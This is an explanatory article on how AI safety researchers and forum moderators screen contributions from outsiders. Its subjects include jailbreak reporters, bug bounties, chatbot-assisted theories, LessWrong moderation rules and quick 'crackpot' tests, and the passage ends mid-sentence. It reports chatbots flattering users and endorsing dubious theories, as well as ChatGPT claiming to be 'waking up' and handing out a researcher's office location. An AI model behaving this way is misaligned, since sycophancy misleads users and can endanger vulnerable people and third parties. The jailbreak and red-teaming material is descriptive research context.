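# How AI safety researchers sort contributions from outsiders and amateurs

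## Who the outsiders are and what they send

AI safety is the research field that tries to prevent artificial intelligence systems from causing harm, whether through misuse, malfunction or the pursuit of goals their makers never intended. Alignment is the branch that tries to make systems pursue what people do intend. Companies, universities, government institutes and non-profit groups employ people full time on these questions. They also receive a steady flow of material from outsiders: theories of how to align a future AI, reports of chatbots misbehaving, ways round a model's safeguards, and accounts of strange things a model wrote. Most of it is of little use, but some has mattered. The people able to tell the difference have little time, so they triage the material, sorting it by how much attention it deserves before anyone examines it in full.

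An outsider here is someone who contributes work to an organization that doesn't employ them and didn't commission the work. An amateur is an outsider with no professional standing in the field.

Most of what outsiders now send concerns large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Developers train an LLM on a very large amount of text until it can continue a text plausibly, then train it further to be helpful and to refuse certain requests. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what those safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak is one method that works across a set of forbidden requests.

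Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses. The term comes from war games, in which a red team plays the enemy, and its meaning is looser in AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the search as the work of "dedicated individuals or teams", which suggests people with an assignment. In computer security, too, a red team has permission to attack. But Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, apply the term to third parties who test released systems with or without the company's explicit consent. By that definition, a student who spends an evening trying to break ChatGPT in order to report what goes wrong is red teaming.

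### Why the field leans on informal contributions

AI safety is young, and much of its early work appeared on web forums. The best known is the AI Alignment Forum, which opened in 2018. According to the reasoning quoted in the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry, its founders might have started a conference or journal two decades earlier, but they expected an online forum to provide faster and more comprehensive peer review. By the forum's own count, several hundred researchers had written about two thousand posts and nine thousand comments there by the time it was nearly three years old. Formal peer review is still developing. *An Alignment Journal*, which announces a new peer-reviewed journal with Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay as managing editors, describes peer review in alignment as "particularly fragmented", partly because some kinds of work have no suitable pool of reviewers.

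The other reason is that anyone with an account can question, in ordinary language, the same chatbot that millions of people use. According to *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023), screenshots of jailbreaks spread over Twitter and Reddit after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and each time a large technology company released a new LLM, people exposed failures in public within hours. The paper also cites a study by Yu and colleagues in which 92 participants from varied backgrounds tried to jailbreak LLMs. People without computational training managed it, although those who rated their own knowledge higher tended to succeed more often.

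Developers have reason to want this help. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers cannot find every critical flaw themselves, especially when customers use a system in ways nobody considered during development.

### The senders

The best source on early jailbreakers is the set of 28 interviews that Inie and her co-authors conducted in December 2022 and January 2023. Job titles ranged from distinguished engineer, associate professor and penetration tester to artist, student, "not working" and "inventory at a weed farm". Eight of the 28 had doctorates, two gave high school as their highest education, and one had dropped out of community college. Most were motivated by curiosity and fun, with some concern about the harm LLMs might do. A few prolific people kept collections of jailbreaks that model developers consulted. The interviewers started with the most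 active voices online and asked each for more names, so the sample describes the visible and well-connected jailbreakers of that early period.

Security hunters come from an older trade, in which people look for faults in software and report them for money. They usually work through a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders for reports of defined kinds of flaw. OpenAI's security bounty paid for reports of 409 vulnerabilities between April 2023 and March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The company has since raised its top payment to nearly $172,000 (Ticong, 2026, *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*).

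Outsiders also include academics, some from distant fields. *For Those Who May Find Themselves on the Red Team* (2025) argues that literary scholars must engage with interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside a model, because much of what is strange about these systems lies in their relation to language. It also calls the scenario in which an AI becomes sentient and fights back "completely fabulated". An outsider may bring useful expertise while rejecting the premises of many of the people who would review the work.

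Some outsiders send theories. LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the alignment debate takes place, keeps a public record of the posts its moderators reject. In this *Moderation Log*, one writer describes an idea that "struck me blind" during household chores. Since 2025, many such writers have worked with a chatbot. In *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, the pseudonymous blogger eggsyntax (2025) describes the typical case: someone with no peer-reviewed work in the area, whose theory combines several fields and uses words like "recursive", "quantum" and "coherence", and whose LLM has confirmed the importance of the discovery over a long conversation. The post is kind to these people but blunt about their odds, and insists that an LLM's involvement is no reason in itself to dismiss an idea. Though hard to identify by name or affiliation, eggsyntax has led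 a team testing whether LLMs can propose and test hypotheses in toy scientific domains.

Ordinary users are the largest group, and most of them never set out to test anything. In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, Shen and colleagues (2021) named the practice of users noticing and investigating harmful behaviour in systems they use daily. They argued that these users can catch problems that organised audits miss, regardless of how much they know about the underlying algorithm. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) cites search engines, review sites and machine translation as places where users found harmful behaviour that expert auditors had missed. These cases predate chatbots, but users have the same advantage in testing chatbots because they bring languages, jobs and family situations that no test team contains.

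The newest senders are AI agents, systems that can take actions such as browsing and sending mail. Tom's Guide, relaying a New York Times story, reports that an agent called "Isabella Cognita", running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, emailed the AI researcher Cameron Berg about his paper on LLMs that report subjective experience. The Cambridge philosopher Henry Shevlin received a similar message with the subject line "A note from an unusual reader", according to Fast Company Middle East's *What happens when an AI agent decides to email you*.

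Contributors don't divide neatly into insiders and outsiders. Inie's interviewees included people from Microsoft and Google, and a Google engineer who probes ChatGPT is an outsider to OpenAI but hardly an amateur. Longpre, Kapoor and their co-authors, drawing on informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, report a strong impression that knowing OpenAI employees improves a researcher's chances of getting into the company's access programmes, while people without connections may never hear back. Forums also provide for different levels of experience. *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (2018), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early alignment group, presented the site's link with LessWrong as a way for newcomers to take part while established researchers kept a space for specialist talk. The AI Alignment Forum vets both members and submissions heavily,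 and advises beginners to post on LessWrong first for feedback.

### Theories, flaw reports and observations

For triage, the sender's identity tells a reviewer less than the way in which someone could check the contribution.

Reviewers have to judge a theory by its argument. If a hobbyist proposes a training method that would keep any future AI obedient, no one can test it on that AI, so a reviewer has to follow the reasoning, look for a step that assumes what it should prove, and know the literature well enough to recognise an idea that others have already tried. This takes expertise and time. Many submissions are too vague even to be wrong. Eggsyntax, replying to a commenter, describes the common failure as a set of fuzzy claims whose terms are too imprecise to describe anything concrete about the world. The advice to people who send such work is to extract a testable prediction and run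 the experiment, which shifts work from the reviewer to the sender. A commenter on the post objected that plenty of real science starts without a hypothesis, and suggested a test that also puts more of the work on the sender, which is to ask whether they know the state of the art and have done the hard work of making the idea useful to other scientists.

A flaw report is a written claim, with evidence, that an AI system has a flaw, meaning conditions or behaviour that violate a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. A flaw need not have caused harm yet. *FLARE-AI* calls a real event that has already caused harm, loss or a policy violation an "incident". The receiver checks a flaw report mainly by following the reporter's steps to see whether the same thing happens. Anthropic asks anyone who finds a safety issue for enough detail to replicate it, and under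 the rules of its security bounty it pays nothing for a report with too little detail to reproduce.

LLMs complicate reproduction in two ways. First, the same input can produce different outputs, so a single success proves little. For one class of attack, in which hostile text hijacks a user's AI agent, OpenAI (2026) requires the behaviour to appear at least half the time. Second, "Claude" or "ChatGPT" can refer to many versions, modes and products. A developer needs to know which version the reporter used and how they accessed it, but Longpre and colleagues found that most reporting forms collect only the model's name. Reproducing a flaw also doesn't show whether it matters. Developers settle that through the scope of their programmes, meaning the published rules on which reports they will consider.

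An observation of odd behaviour is harder to handle, because the sender has noticed something without knowing what it is. In Scientific American's *If a Chatbot Tells You It Is Conscious, Should You Believe It?*, a researcher recalls that dozens of ChatGPT users wrote early in 2025 to ask whether the model was conscious, because it was telling them that it was "waking up". If a second person gets the same sentence from the same model, that confirms only that the model produces it. To learn what the sentence means, someone has to do a follow-up study in which they vary the conversation, compare model versions and find out what in the training causes the behaviour.

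Those emails offered little support for the theory that "my chatbot is conscious," but they were evidence of a real problem. A researcher who had received such messages, some from people in a mental health crisis, told Nautilus that part of the problem was how OpenAI had tuned that version of ChatGPT, and that the consequences came to light too late. A reviewer who judged the emails only by their conclusion would have missed that evidence.

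### The receivers and what they can do

A receiver can ignore a submission, reject it with reasons, ask for more, reward it or act on it, though few can do all five.

The safety and security teams at AI companies come closest to being the natural recipients of reports about a model, since only the developer can retrain or restrict it. Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2025) lists four reporting channels: a web form for security vulnerabilities, private bug bounties, an email address for jailbreaks and other safety issues, and informal contact with researchers. OpenAI runs separate safety and security bounties, and their teams may pass reports to each other. Having so many channels makes reporting harder. Longpre, Zhu and their co-authors found that even experienced researchers struggle to work out where a report belongs, and they see this as one reason why so many jailbreaks end up on social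 media.

Forum moderators can publish a post, decline it or tell its author how to improve it, but they have no power over any model. The reward they can offer is an audience. Judges of prizes and open calls can award money, but they assess entries against a question fixed in advance, so a good answer to a different question may earn nothing.

An individual researcher with a public email address is in the weakest position, with no staff, no published rules and no duty to reply. Such a person can study an observation or pass it on, but neither is dependable. The researcher in Nautilus wrote to OpenAI about the distressed users and says that the company left support emails unanswered or had bots answer them. ChatGPT had been giving out the researcher's office location, and one user came to the door. Other consciousness researchers, who were getting more and more similar emails, wrote a single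 public guide for everyone who might send one, as they explain in *Growing reports of conscious AI from chat interactions*.

Anyone sorting contributions will sometimes reject a worthwhile one and sometimes let through a worthless one, which then uses up review time. Making a given screening method stricter reduces the second error but increases the first. A receiver who read only submissions from people with doctorates would save many hours, but would have shut out most of the 28 jailbreakers whom Inie and her colleagues interviewed. Wrongful rejections are also harder to notice, because a reviewer knows when a bad paper has taken up an afternoon but can't tell whether an unopened paper was good. This is part of why LessWrong displays rejected posts publicly. In *[New] Rejected Content Section* the moderators describe their judgement as fallible, acknowledge that they often disagree with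 each other, and say they want other people to be able to catch their mistakes.

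## The cost of reading everything and the quick tests reviewers use

How many good submissions a reviewer should be prepared to lose depends on what it costs to find them. Reading a submission is worthwhile when the chance that it is good, multiplied by the value of a good one, exceeds the cost of reading it:

chance × value > cost

If one submission in a hundred is good and a proper review takes half an hour, reading them all makes sense only when a good one is worth more than 50 hours of the reviewer's time.

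Reading a submission is rarely the only work it creates. *P v NP Papers Galore* (2025) describes the mail received by Lance Fortnow, who wrote a book on P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. Fortnow used to receive about one claimed solution a month, then got seven in two weeks, one of them with 41 follow-up emails. Most colleagues ignore such messages. Fortnow usually tries to reply once, but most authors write back, and Fortnow has no time to continue the conversation. The papers "rarely (really never)" offer any new insight. If the chance of a good one really is zero, ignoring them all is correct, however valuable a solution would be. In AI safety, the chance is small but not zero, since outsiders have sometimes been right.

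### What a one-minute screen saves

Most reviewers therefore screen before they read. To know how well a screen works, one needs the share of submissions that are good, the rate at which good ones pass and the rate at which bad ones pass. Together these fix the screen's precision, which is the share of passing submissions that are good:

precision = (good share × good pass rate) ÷ (good share × good pass rate + bad share × bad pass rate)

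In an invented example, a thousand submissions arrive, of which 10 are good. A one-minute screen passes 80% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones, so 8 good and about 50 bad submissions go through. Of the 58 that pass, 14% are good. The screening takes just under 17 hours, and half-hour reviews of the 58 take another 29. The total is about 45 hours, compared with 500 for reading everything, but the screen rejects 2 good submissions.

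The 2 lost submissions are among about 942 rejects. Reading all of the rejects would take 471 hours, or about 236 hours for each good submission recovered. A routine flaw report isn't worth that much time. An idea that averted a catastrophe would be worth far more, but the reviewer has no way of knowing whether the rejects include one.

More bad submissions make the good ones much harder to find. If the same 10 good submissions arrive among 10,000, the good share falls tenfold, to one in a thousand.

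| | Read all 1,000 | Screen 1,000 | Screen 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good submissions received | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Submissions fully reviewed | 1,000 | 58 | 508 |
| Good ones found | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Share of reviewed that are good | 1% | 14% | 1.6% |
| Total hours | 500 | 45 | 420 |
| Hours per good one found | 50 | 5.7 | 53 |

The screen is as accurate as before, but each good submission now takes slightly more work to find than it did when the reviewer read everything in the smaller pile. To get back to 14%, the screen would have to pass only 0.5% of bad submissions while passing 80% of good ones. A second test could do this if it caught different faults from the first. Often it won't, because the same papers tend to fail on formatting, citations and tone together, so a reviewer who checks all three may learn little more than from checking one.

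Real screening can be as quick as the invented kind. In 2025 a LessWrong moderator described getting about a dozen posts a day that were "obviously written by AI" and spending 5 to 15 minutes a day "skimming and quickly rejecting them", which is 25 to 75 seconds per post. Half an hour on each would take six hours a day. The moderator's figures were estimates given during an argument, and the true time per post may have been shorter, because the moderator also linked to twelve such posts from the previous twelve hours and said there had been more.

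The argument arose under *NATO is dangerously unaware of its military vulnerability*, a post about drone warfare whose author had used an LLM to turn a handwritten draft into flowing prose. A moderator told the author that the post was useful, but that the site would have rejected it if it had come from a new user. So the moderators know that their screen produces false rejections, and they accept them. *Policy for LLM writing on LessWrong* requires a piece to be "reliably true, with low cost to moderator attention," so being true is not enough.

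LLMs have also made it harder to tell how much effort went into a post. A commenter on *Wholly AI-generated posts should not be allowed on the EA Forum*, a complaint by a daily reader of the effective altruism movement's discussion site, pointed out that a post normally takes much longer to write than to read. Its existence therefore used to show that somebody had thought the idea worth some effort, but a long generated post doesn't show that. Others in the discussion wanted readers to judge posts on their merits and sort them by voting, but the length of generated posts makes their merits slow to assess. The head of the team that runs the forum was reluctant to adopt a blanket rule, and cited a high-quality post that its two authors might never have written without speaking their detailed thoughts into an LLM.

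Better LLMs won't necessarily reduce reviewers' workload. *Could A.I. be good for scientists but bad for science?* (2026) reports that the computer scientists Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth, who have produced proofs with an LLM, worry that the effort needed to write polished, correct papers is falling faster than the effort needed to judge whether they matter.

### The crackpot index

Reviewers who screen a submission in one minute need specific signs to look for. Scientists who receive many unsolicited theories have drawn up lists of warning signs, and the most famous is partly a joke. *The Crackpot Index* (1998), by the mathematical physicist John Baez, starts each "potentially revolutionary" contribution to physics at minus 5 points and adds points for its faults. A statement that is widely agreed to be false adds 1 point, a vacuous one 2 and a logically inconsistent one 3. Each word in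 capital letters adds 5. Using a new term without properly defining it adds 10, naming something after oneself 20, and comparing oneself to Galileo 40. The largest penalty, 50 points, is for claiming a revolutionary theory without giving concrete testable predictions.

Most of these points are for how the author behaves. The logician Greg Restall (2003), in *A Crackpot Index*, noted with amusement that outright inconsistency adds few points compared with nearly everything else. A theory with five contradictions and no other faults scores 10, while a sound theory scores 15 if its author begins by saying they have worked on it for twelve years and stresses that they worked alone.

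The index would wrongly reject someone like that second author, who is isolated, proud and unfamiliar with the manners of the profession. It also adds 30 points for allusions to time spent in an asylum, which has no bearing on whether a theory is true. *The PrimePages' Crackpot index*, Chris Caldwell's adaptation for a mailing list on prime numbers, makes the bias against outsiders explicit by subtracting 5 points for each refereed publication in a closely related area. This deduction may well make the screen more precise, but an amateur can never earn it.

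Physicists can check a new theory against a long record of experiments. Alignment theories often concern systems that nobody has built, so the Crackpot Index's 50-point penalty for lacking testable predictions would also count against some respectable work. An author can also lower the score without improving the theory by asking a chatbot to remove the boasting, the capitals and the references to Galileo.

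### Aaronson's ten signs

*Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, gives a different list of tests, based on the text alone. Aaronson wrote it in January 2008, after several people had asked for an opinion on a claimed solution to a well-known problem, and asked how to decide "in ten minutes or less" whether such a paper is worth reading. Aaronson feared both going down in history as the reactionary who failed to recognise a genius and spending a lifetime proofreading crackpots. The author's identity also carries information, but Aaronson set it aside because of the danger of elitism.

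Some of the signs concern presentation. The authors don't use TeX, the standard typesetting system for mathematics, spend pages on textbook material, or write effusively about philosophical implications. Others concern how the paper relates to what mathematicians already know. The authors misunderstand the question, build on no previous work, or contradict a known impossibility result without mentioning it. The rest concern the argument. By the end, the authors say only that their method "seems to work", or they jump into technicalities without a new idea, or their techniques look too weak for the problem. The argument may also prove too much. If an argument that one kind of puzzle takes exponentially long to solve would apply equally well to a kind that computers already solve quickly, it is wrong, and the reviewer can reject it without finding the faulty line.

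This last test is the most useful for other fields. A reviewer of an alignment proposal can ask whether its reasoning would also imply that an obviously dangerous system is safe. But such tests are quick only for people who have already done the work behind them. Aaronson spent four months proving an impossibility result, and could then reject papers that contradicted it without reading them. Reviewers of alignment theories have fewer such results to rely on.

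Aaronson knew from the start that the signs could lead reviewers to reject good papers. David Deutsch and Lov Grover wrote breakthrough papers without TeX, and a commenter added the topologist Cliff Taubes as another example. Another commenter argued that a celebrated paper giving a fast test for prime numbers failed three of the signs: no new idea, no previous work and weak techniques. Aaronson disagreed, having seen a big new idea in it when he first read it. Two informed readers applied the same signs to the same paper and got opposite answers, which suggests that the screen's accuracy depends heavily on the reader.

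The list also misses subtle mistakes in competent papers, which show few signs of crankery. Only a full review will catch these mistakes. Aaronson's *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)* records that a 2019 blog post welcomed a claimed proof of a conjecture he had posed with Andris Ambainis about the limits of quantum computers. The proof's authors later retracted it because of an apparently fatal flaw in one lemma.

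A recent case in mathematics shows how a reviewer could make the opposite error and reject a sound proof. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 AI-generated results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the difficulty of finding even approximate solutions to many optimization problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) reports the first reactions of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for much of her career. She found the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. It invoked earlier work without explaining why known impossibility results didn't rule out the proof, and its citations were often irrelevant and confusing. A reviewer with ten minutes and Aaronson's list would have had good grounds to reject it, but the proof came with a certificate from Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written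 in its formal language.

Reviewers can avoid relying on these signs when a proof has been checked by computer in Lean. In 2008 Aaronson dismissed the suggestion that everyone should write computer-checkable proofs, saying that it would help, as would everyone wearing a seat belt, but that the patient was already in the emergency room. In 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence used an Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) accepted the proof before understanding it, citing the Lean certificate and the human experts who had already gone through the argument.

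Someone still has to check what a certificate certifies. In the comments on Fortnow's post, one author cited a version written for Coq, another proof checker, to defend a claimed proof that P and NP differ. A reader opened the file and found that the theorem had the right name, but its entire content was "True", which a checker accepts at once. Another commenter sensibly suggested having someone else write the formal statement before the author supplies the proof.

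Correctness doesn't settle whether a paper is worth reading, either. About a month after OpenAI's release, a mathematician writing in *Blog posts from 2026* (2026) reported that most colleagues they consulted were in no rush to read the papers, and that people were debating whether they needed to decipher them at all. The certificate made it nearly certain that a paper was right, but the paper was no easier to read, and readers still couldn't tell what they would gain from it. Most alignment theories can't even be certified this way, because no one can write "this AI will remain honest" as a formal statement without first settling most of what is in dispute.

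Signs that depend on presentation are becoming less reliable, because a chatbot will format anyone's paper in TeX and write it in fluent academic prose. The research institute Data & Society describes how this affects moderators at arXiv, the preprint server where many mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review. They now have to judge the substance of arguments instead of surface fluency, which is healthier but takes more time.

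### Signs of a chatbot-assisted theory

Fortnow responded to the flood by asking authors to do some of the work themselves. He said people who claim a fast algorithm for hard problems should use it to break a public encryption challenge or mine bitcoin. Everyone else should first ask an AI system for a critical review: "If you can't convince AI, you're not likely to convince me." The author with the empty Coq theorem replied that ChatGPT had already reviewed the work and flagged no logical errors.

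*Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, a 2025 post by eggsyntax, tries to address this problem. Besides the mixed fields, the vocabulary and the chatbot's approval, its warning signs include a conversation of more than eight turns and an LLM whose memory of the user is switched on. The LLM may also have praised the contributor's brilliance, assured them that they weren't crazy, or treated their doubts as further evidence that the idea was valid. Another sign is that the contributor is puzzled that experts don't reply.

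These signs measure how much opportunity a chatbot has had to mislead someone. Reviewers can't see many of them because they read the document and not the conversation behind it. They can see the vocabulary and the author's lack of publications, but these are the signs most likely to produce false rejections. The list of suspicious keywords includes "recursive" and "emergent", yet people in AI safety routinely discuss recursive self-improvement and emergent behaviour. A self-taught researcher who combined two fields and used an LLM to tidy the mathematics would match several signs and could still be right. Eggsyntax treats a match as a reason for the work's author to run three checks and doesn't propose rejecting anyone on this basis.

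The first check is a critique from an LLM that hasn't discussed the theory with the author before. The author opens a new account with a leading model, or at least turns off all memory and personalization, and decides in advance how much weight to give the answer. They attach the theory and ask for a careful analysis of whether it is valid and novel, whether the mathematics is right, and whether its creator has been fooled. The prompt doesn't say whose work it is, because LLMs tend to validate a user's own ideas. Eggsyntax warns against taking a bad verdict back to the original chatbot, which may well explain it away.

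Unless the work is pure mathematics, the author should next preregister the experiment by publicly recording the predicted result and the planned analysis before running it. The prediction should be quantitative and one that rival theories don't make.

If the idea survives both, the author writes the shortest and clearest account they can, with links to the critique, the preregistration and the raw data. One sentence on why the result matters is enough. In 2008, Aaronson similarly advised people emailing academics to keep the message to a couple of paragraphs, explain why they chose that person, and ask a clear question.

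A submission can be too brief, though. The post originally linked to a letter by GPT-5 that introduced Einstein's special relativity as if to a sceptical stranger. A commenter said the letter had set off their "quackery filter", since it contained no equations and offered to send them on request. Eggsyntax agreed to drop it. A false theory would have been just as easy to present in that form, and a test helps reviewers only if it is harder to pass with a false theory than with a true one.

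### Steiner's objection

Charlie Steiner, the commenter who objected that real science often starts without a hypothesis, had further criticisms of the second check. Steiner argued that researchers also contribute by building equipment, explaining results that others have collected, designing good experiments for others to carry out, and finding simpler theories that make the same predictions as current ones. In Steiner's view, science is a cultural process of people working things out together and can't be reduced to "jumping through a discrete set of hoops". Steiner also warned that if the steps were presented as the definition of science, the intended readers would see them as a weapon for winning the argument against them.

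But Steiner also defended the steps as a great way to convince people who don't want to do much work. A preregistered result reduces the effort of reading a submission and raises the chance that the effort will be worthwhile. Reviewers can reasonably ask a stranger for one, though a theory without one may still be true.

Eggsyntax agreed with most of this but kept the section roughly as it was, arguing that a longer post would lose the readers who needed it. More importantly, Eggsyntax thought readers whom a chatbot had fooled would seize on any statement that a hypothesis isn't always necessary and assume their own idea was an exception. Eggsyntax called the balance "really imperfect" and asked for suggestions. Steiner's account of science is better, but Eggsyntax's reply is persuasive about these readers. Neither of them defended the second check as a rule for reviewers to use in rejecting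 submissions.

Another commenter complained that the checks ignore importance. For example, a count of the people in a classroom is novel and testable but doesn't merit a paper. Eggsyntax replied that importance was too subjective for a short guide. The checks therefore help reviewers estimate how likely a theory is to be sound, but reviewers have to judge its importance themselves.

### How accurate are the tests?

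Readers of eggsyntax's post tried the fresh-model prompt. One submitted an old essay, which they called "crank-flavored", claiming that aging extends lifespan. Gemini 2.5 Pro praised it lavishly, GPT-5 Thinking was more critical, and Claude Opus 4.1's assessment came closest to the reader's own. Another reader submitted about 200 kilobytes of AI-generated theory. GPT-5 Pro ranked it above several well-known essays when asked to compare them, but a differently worded prompt got it classed as the work of a crank. After more trials, eggsyntax planned to stop recommending Gemini because its responses were too flattering.

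All of these models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may do better. The larger problem is that both readers tested only material they already thought was bad. Their trials give a rough idea of how often the models pass bad work, but can't show how often the models reject good work.

No one appears to have measured how accurate these tests are. The closest thing is Aaronson's offhand estimate that the TeX test catches "at least 60%" of wrong breakthroughs. Even if that figure is right, the test is a weak screen. Suppose 10 of 1,000 papers are good, and the test passes all of them along with 40% of the bad ones. Reviewers would still have 406 papers to read, and the share of good ones would rise from 1% to about 2.5%.

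To measure a quick test's accuracy properly, researchers would mix good and bad submissions whose quality was already known, have reviewers apply the test without knowing which were which, and count both the good work rejected and the bad work accepted. Mathematicians could do this fairly easily because, as Aaronson observed, the truth about a proof comes out sooner or later, showing whether the quick judgement was right. A reviewer who rejects an alignment theory in a minute may never learn whether that decision was correct.

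## How forums and preprint servers screen unsolicited theories

Someone with an alignment theory and no contacts in the field can publish it in only a few places where specialists might read it, mainly LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum, the EA Forum and the preprint server arXiv. LessWrong, the EA Forum and arXiv have changed their rules since 2025, mostly because people can now use chatbots to produce long, fluent posts and papers with little effort.

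### A first post on LessWrong

Suppose a retired engineer submits a post to LessWrong proposing to make future AI safe by training it to value human flourishing above everything else. Because this is the engineer's first contribution, a staff member reads it before it appears. The moderators have compared a first post to an admissions essay. They want the first few sentences to say who the post is for and what its main point is, and they hold posts about AI to a higher standard because they get so many.

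If a moderator rejects the post, the engineer usually receives an explanation based on a list of standard reasons, some of which the moderators published in *[New] Rejected Content Section*. The post may be "101-level", with no new point or evidence about AI, or it may ignore earlier discussion that most readers already know. Other grounds for rejection include muddled reasoning, an introduction that hides the post's purpose, and a failure to define terms or express uncertainty. Moderators often add their own comment.

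In 2023 a forum moderator drafted a list of common failures in posts about AI. Some posts proposed that an AI should do something that sounds good in an English sentence, but didn't explain how to make it do that. Others proposed an AI that does nothing, which the moderator called a very expensive rock, since other people would still build AIs that act. The forum's moderators say they welcome challenges to its basic assumptions, but they have little patience with newcomers who ask why people can't just unplug a dangerous AI and haven't read any of the forum's many replies to that question.

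Moderators also turn away some work because it is hard to judge. One wrote that they couldn't tell from the first few paragraphs whether a short story was any good and didn't have time to read the rest, so new users should post something more concrete first. The same reasoning applies to a long theory that makes its main point only at the end. The moderators advise newcomers to start with something short so that they don't write thousands of words before learning of a serious problem.

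The engineer can appeal by messaging the moderators, commenting on the decision in a monthly open thread, or writing a post about the site's moderation in general. The moderators invite all three but don't promise to change their minds. A newcomer with nothing yet approved would also need their approval for the comment or post, so a private message is the only dependable way to appeal.

Newcomers often want a fuller answer than this system gives them. In *Issue with AI alignment*, posted on the EA Forum, a writer whom LessWrong had rejected said they had mainly wanted feedback. They didn't mind being called a "nut job" as long as someone explained why in terms they could follow. A moderator with dozens of submissions to read can't give everyone such an explanation.

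### Reader votes and the public log

LessWrong readers vote posts up or down, giving each post a score called karma. In 2023, when the site's traffic had doubled in a year and the quality of new submissions was falling, the moderators explained why they were reluctant to publish every first post and let readers decide by voting. Voting involves more people in the decision and makes it visible. But many readers have to open a bad post before the votes bury it, and even then it can appear in search results and lists of recent posts. Moderators can spare readers that trouble by blocking the post themselves, but everyone then depends on the judgement of a few people.

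The moderators compromised by blocking bad posts but displaying them in a public log, usually with the reason for rejection. Anyone can search the log for good work or check whether the moderators are being fair. The moderators also argued that newcomers should be less afraid of posting, since a bad post would get quick feedback from the staff instead of downvotes from many readers.

The log's obvious weakness is that few people would want to read it. One user who tried in 2023 found an article in Chinese, an open video message to LessWrong's founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, and an author who heard voices at night. Reading it left the user with sore eyes and more respect for the moderators. Volunteers can find a false rejection by reading the log, but they have little reason to keep looking.

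Voting can also fail now that LLMs write fluently, because readers who skim may upvote a post for sounding right. A moderator reported in 2026 that some poor, clearly LLM-written posts had reached about 20 karma.

### Theories written with chatbots

In mid-2025, the LessWrong moderator Raemon described a new kind of submission in *Raemon's Shortform*, a running series of notes. About 10 to 20 new users a day said they had discovered an "emergent, recursive process" while talking to an LLM, and presented themselves as case studies. Their evidence was usually a conversation in which they had prompted the model into playing an AI that was becoming aware.

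Raemon then revised the estimate because a colleague's count suggested about 8 a day over the previous month, up from an earlier average of less than 1. However, the moderators were processing about 30 new users each morning, and Raemon had the impression that they rejected more than half, and probably more than three-quarters, for low-quality LLM writing. These figures may describe different groups, and the moderators tended to put the job off, so one morning's queue could hold several days' submissions. The count is better evidence than the first guess, and it still shows at least an eightfold rise.

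Chatbots were contributing to the flow of unsolicited theories to LessWrong. One user spent 20 minutes asking several chatbots, including Grok, ChatGPT and Claude, where to post them, and every one suggested LessWrong. ChatGPT also suggested the Alignment Forum. Another user had taken the moderators' numbers as a sign of widespread harm to people's thinking, but found them a little less alarming after learning that chatbots were sending people to LessWrong in particular.

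Raemon asked for someone to write a post that moderators could show to these users. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* (2025), written in response, explains why a chatbot might claim to have woken up or tell its user that they have made a great discovery. Learning to predict text makes a model very good at inferring things about an author from small clues, and its later training favours answers that people rate highly. When a user asks leading questions about consciousness, the model infers that they want a spiritual conversation with a newly awakened AI and plays that part. If the user wants to be a serious researcher on the verge of success, it acts as an excited research assistant.

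*So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* warns that LLMs praise almost anything coherent, and that a model told to be brutally honest will criticise everything, which is no more informative. The post allows that the user's idea may be right, but argues that a paper written with an LLM reads the same whether the idea is valuable or worthless, and that experienced readers who have seen dozens of worthless ones stop at the first signs of LLM prose. It advises people to rewrite the idea without any help, cut it to a few sentences and show it to other humans. This is stricter than eggsyntax's later guide, which recommends a critique from a fresh model.

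A commenter from the research company AE Studio objected that the post made the phenomenon sound like delusion, when nobody knows whether current AI systems can have experiences. The commenter described unpublished experiments in which suppressing a model's deception-related features made it more likely to claim to have experiences. The post's author replied that AIs might be conscious, but almost certainly don't become so because of a special conversation with one user. If a model is conscious at all, it is probably just as conscious when it helps a teenager with geometry. A moderator can therefore reject the claim that a user awakened ChatGPT without settling whether machines can be conscious.

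By early 2026 Raemon was seeing fewer awakenings and more plausible submissions. A typical author had spent months running machine-learning experiments with ChatGPT, admitted not being an expert, and had made what seemed a reasonable effort to check the results. The post used the right technical terms but didn't explain why the experiment should interest anyone. The moderators disagreed about whether the work in a couple of these submissions was legitimate.

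Later that year a few users wrote that Claude had told them it needed to talk to its creators, and asked for help posting its message. Raemon was fairly confident that this was more role-play, but thought that an LLM might one day really be trying to reach its developer. A model raising the matter unprompted while building someone a web application would be stronger evidence than a model raising it in a long conversation about the fate of AI. A commenter suggested a separate website for these messages, where researchers could study them. Raemon worried that the users would reinforce each other's misunderstandings.

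### The March 2026 rule

LessWrong had already restricted LLM writing in 2025, when its *Policy for LLM writing on LessWrong* barred first-time writers from using any AI-generated text. Established users could use an LLM as an assistant if they added significant value, vouched for everything in the result, spent at least a minute on every 50 words and avoided the usual chatbot style. In practice the style condition amounted to a ban. The moderators later admitted that they had enforced it mostly consistently on new users but very inconsistently on existing ones.

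They replaced most of this policy in March 2026 with *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, which defines LLM output by how the author produced the text:

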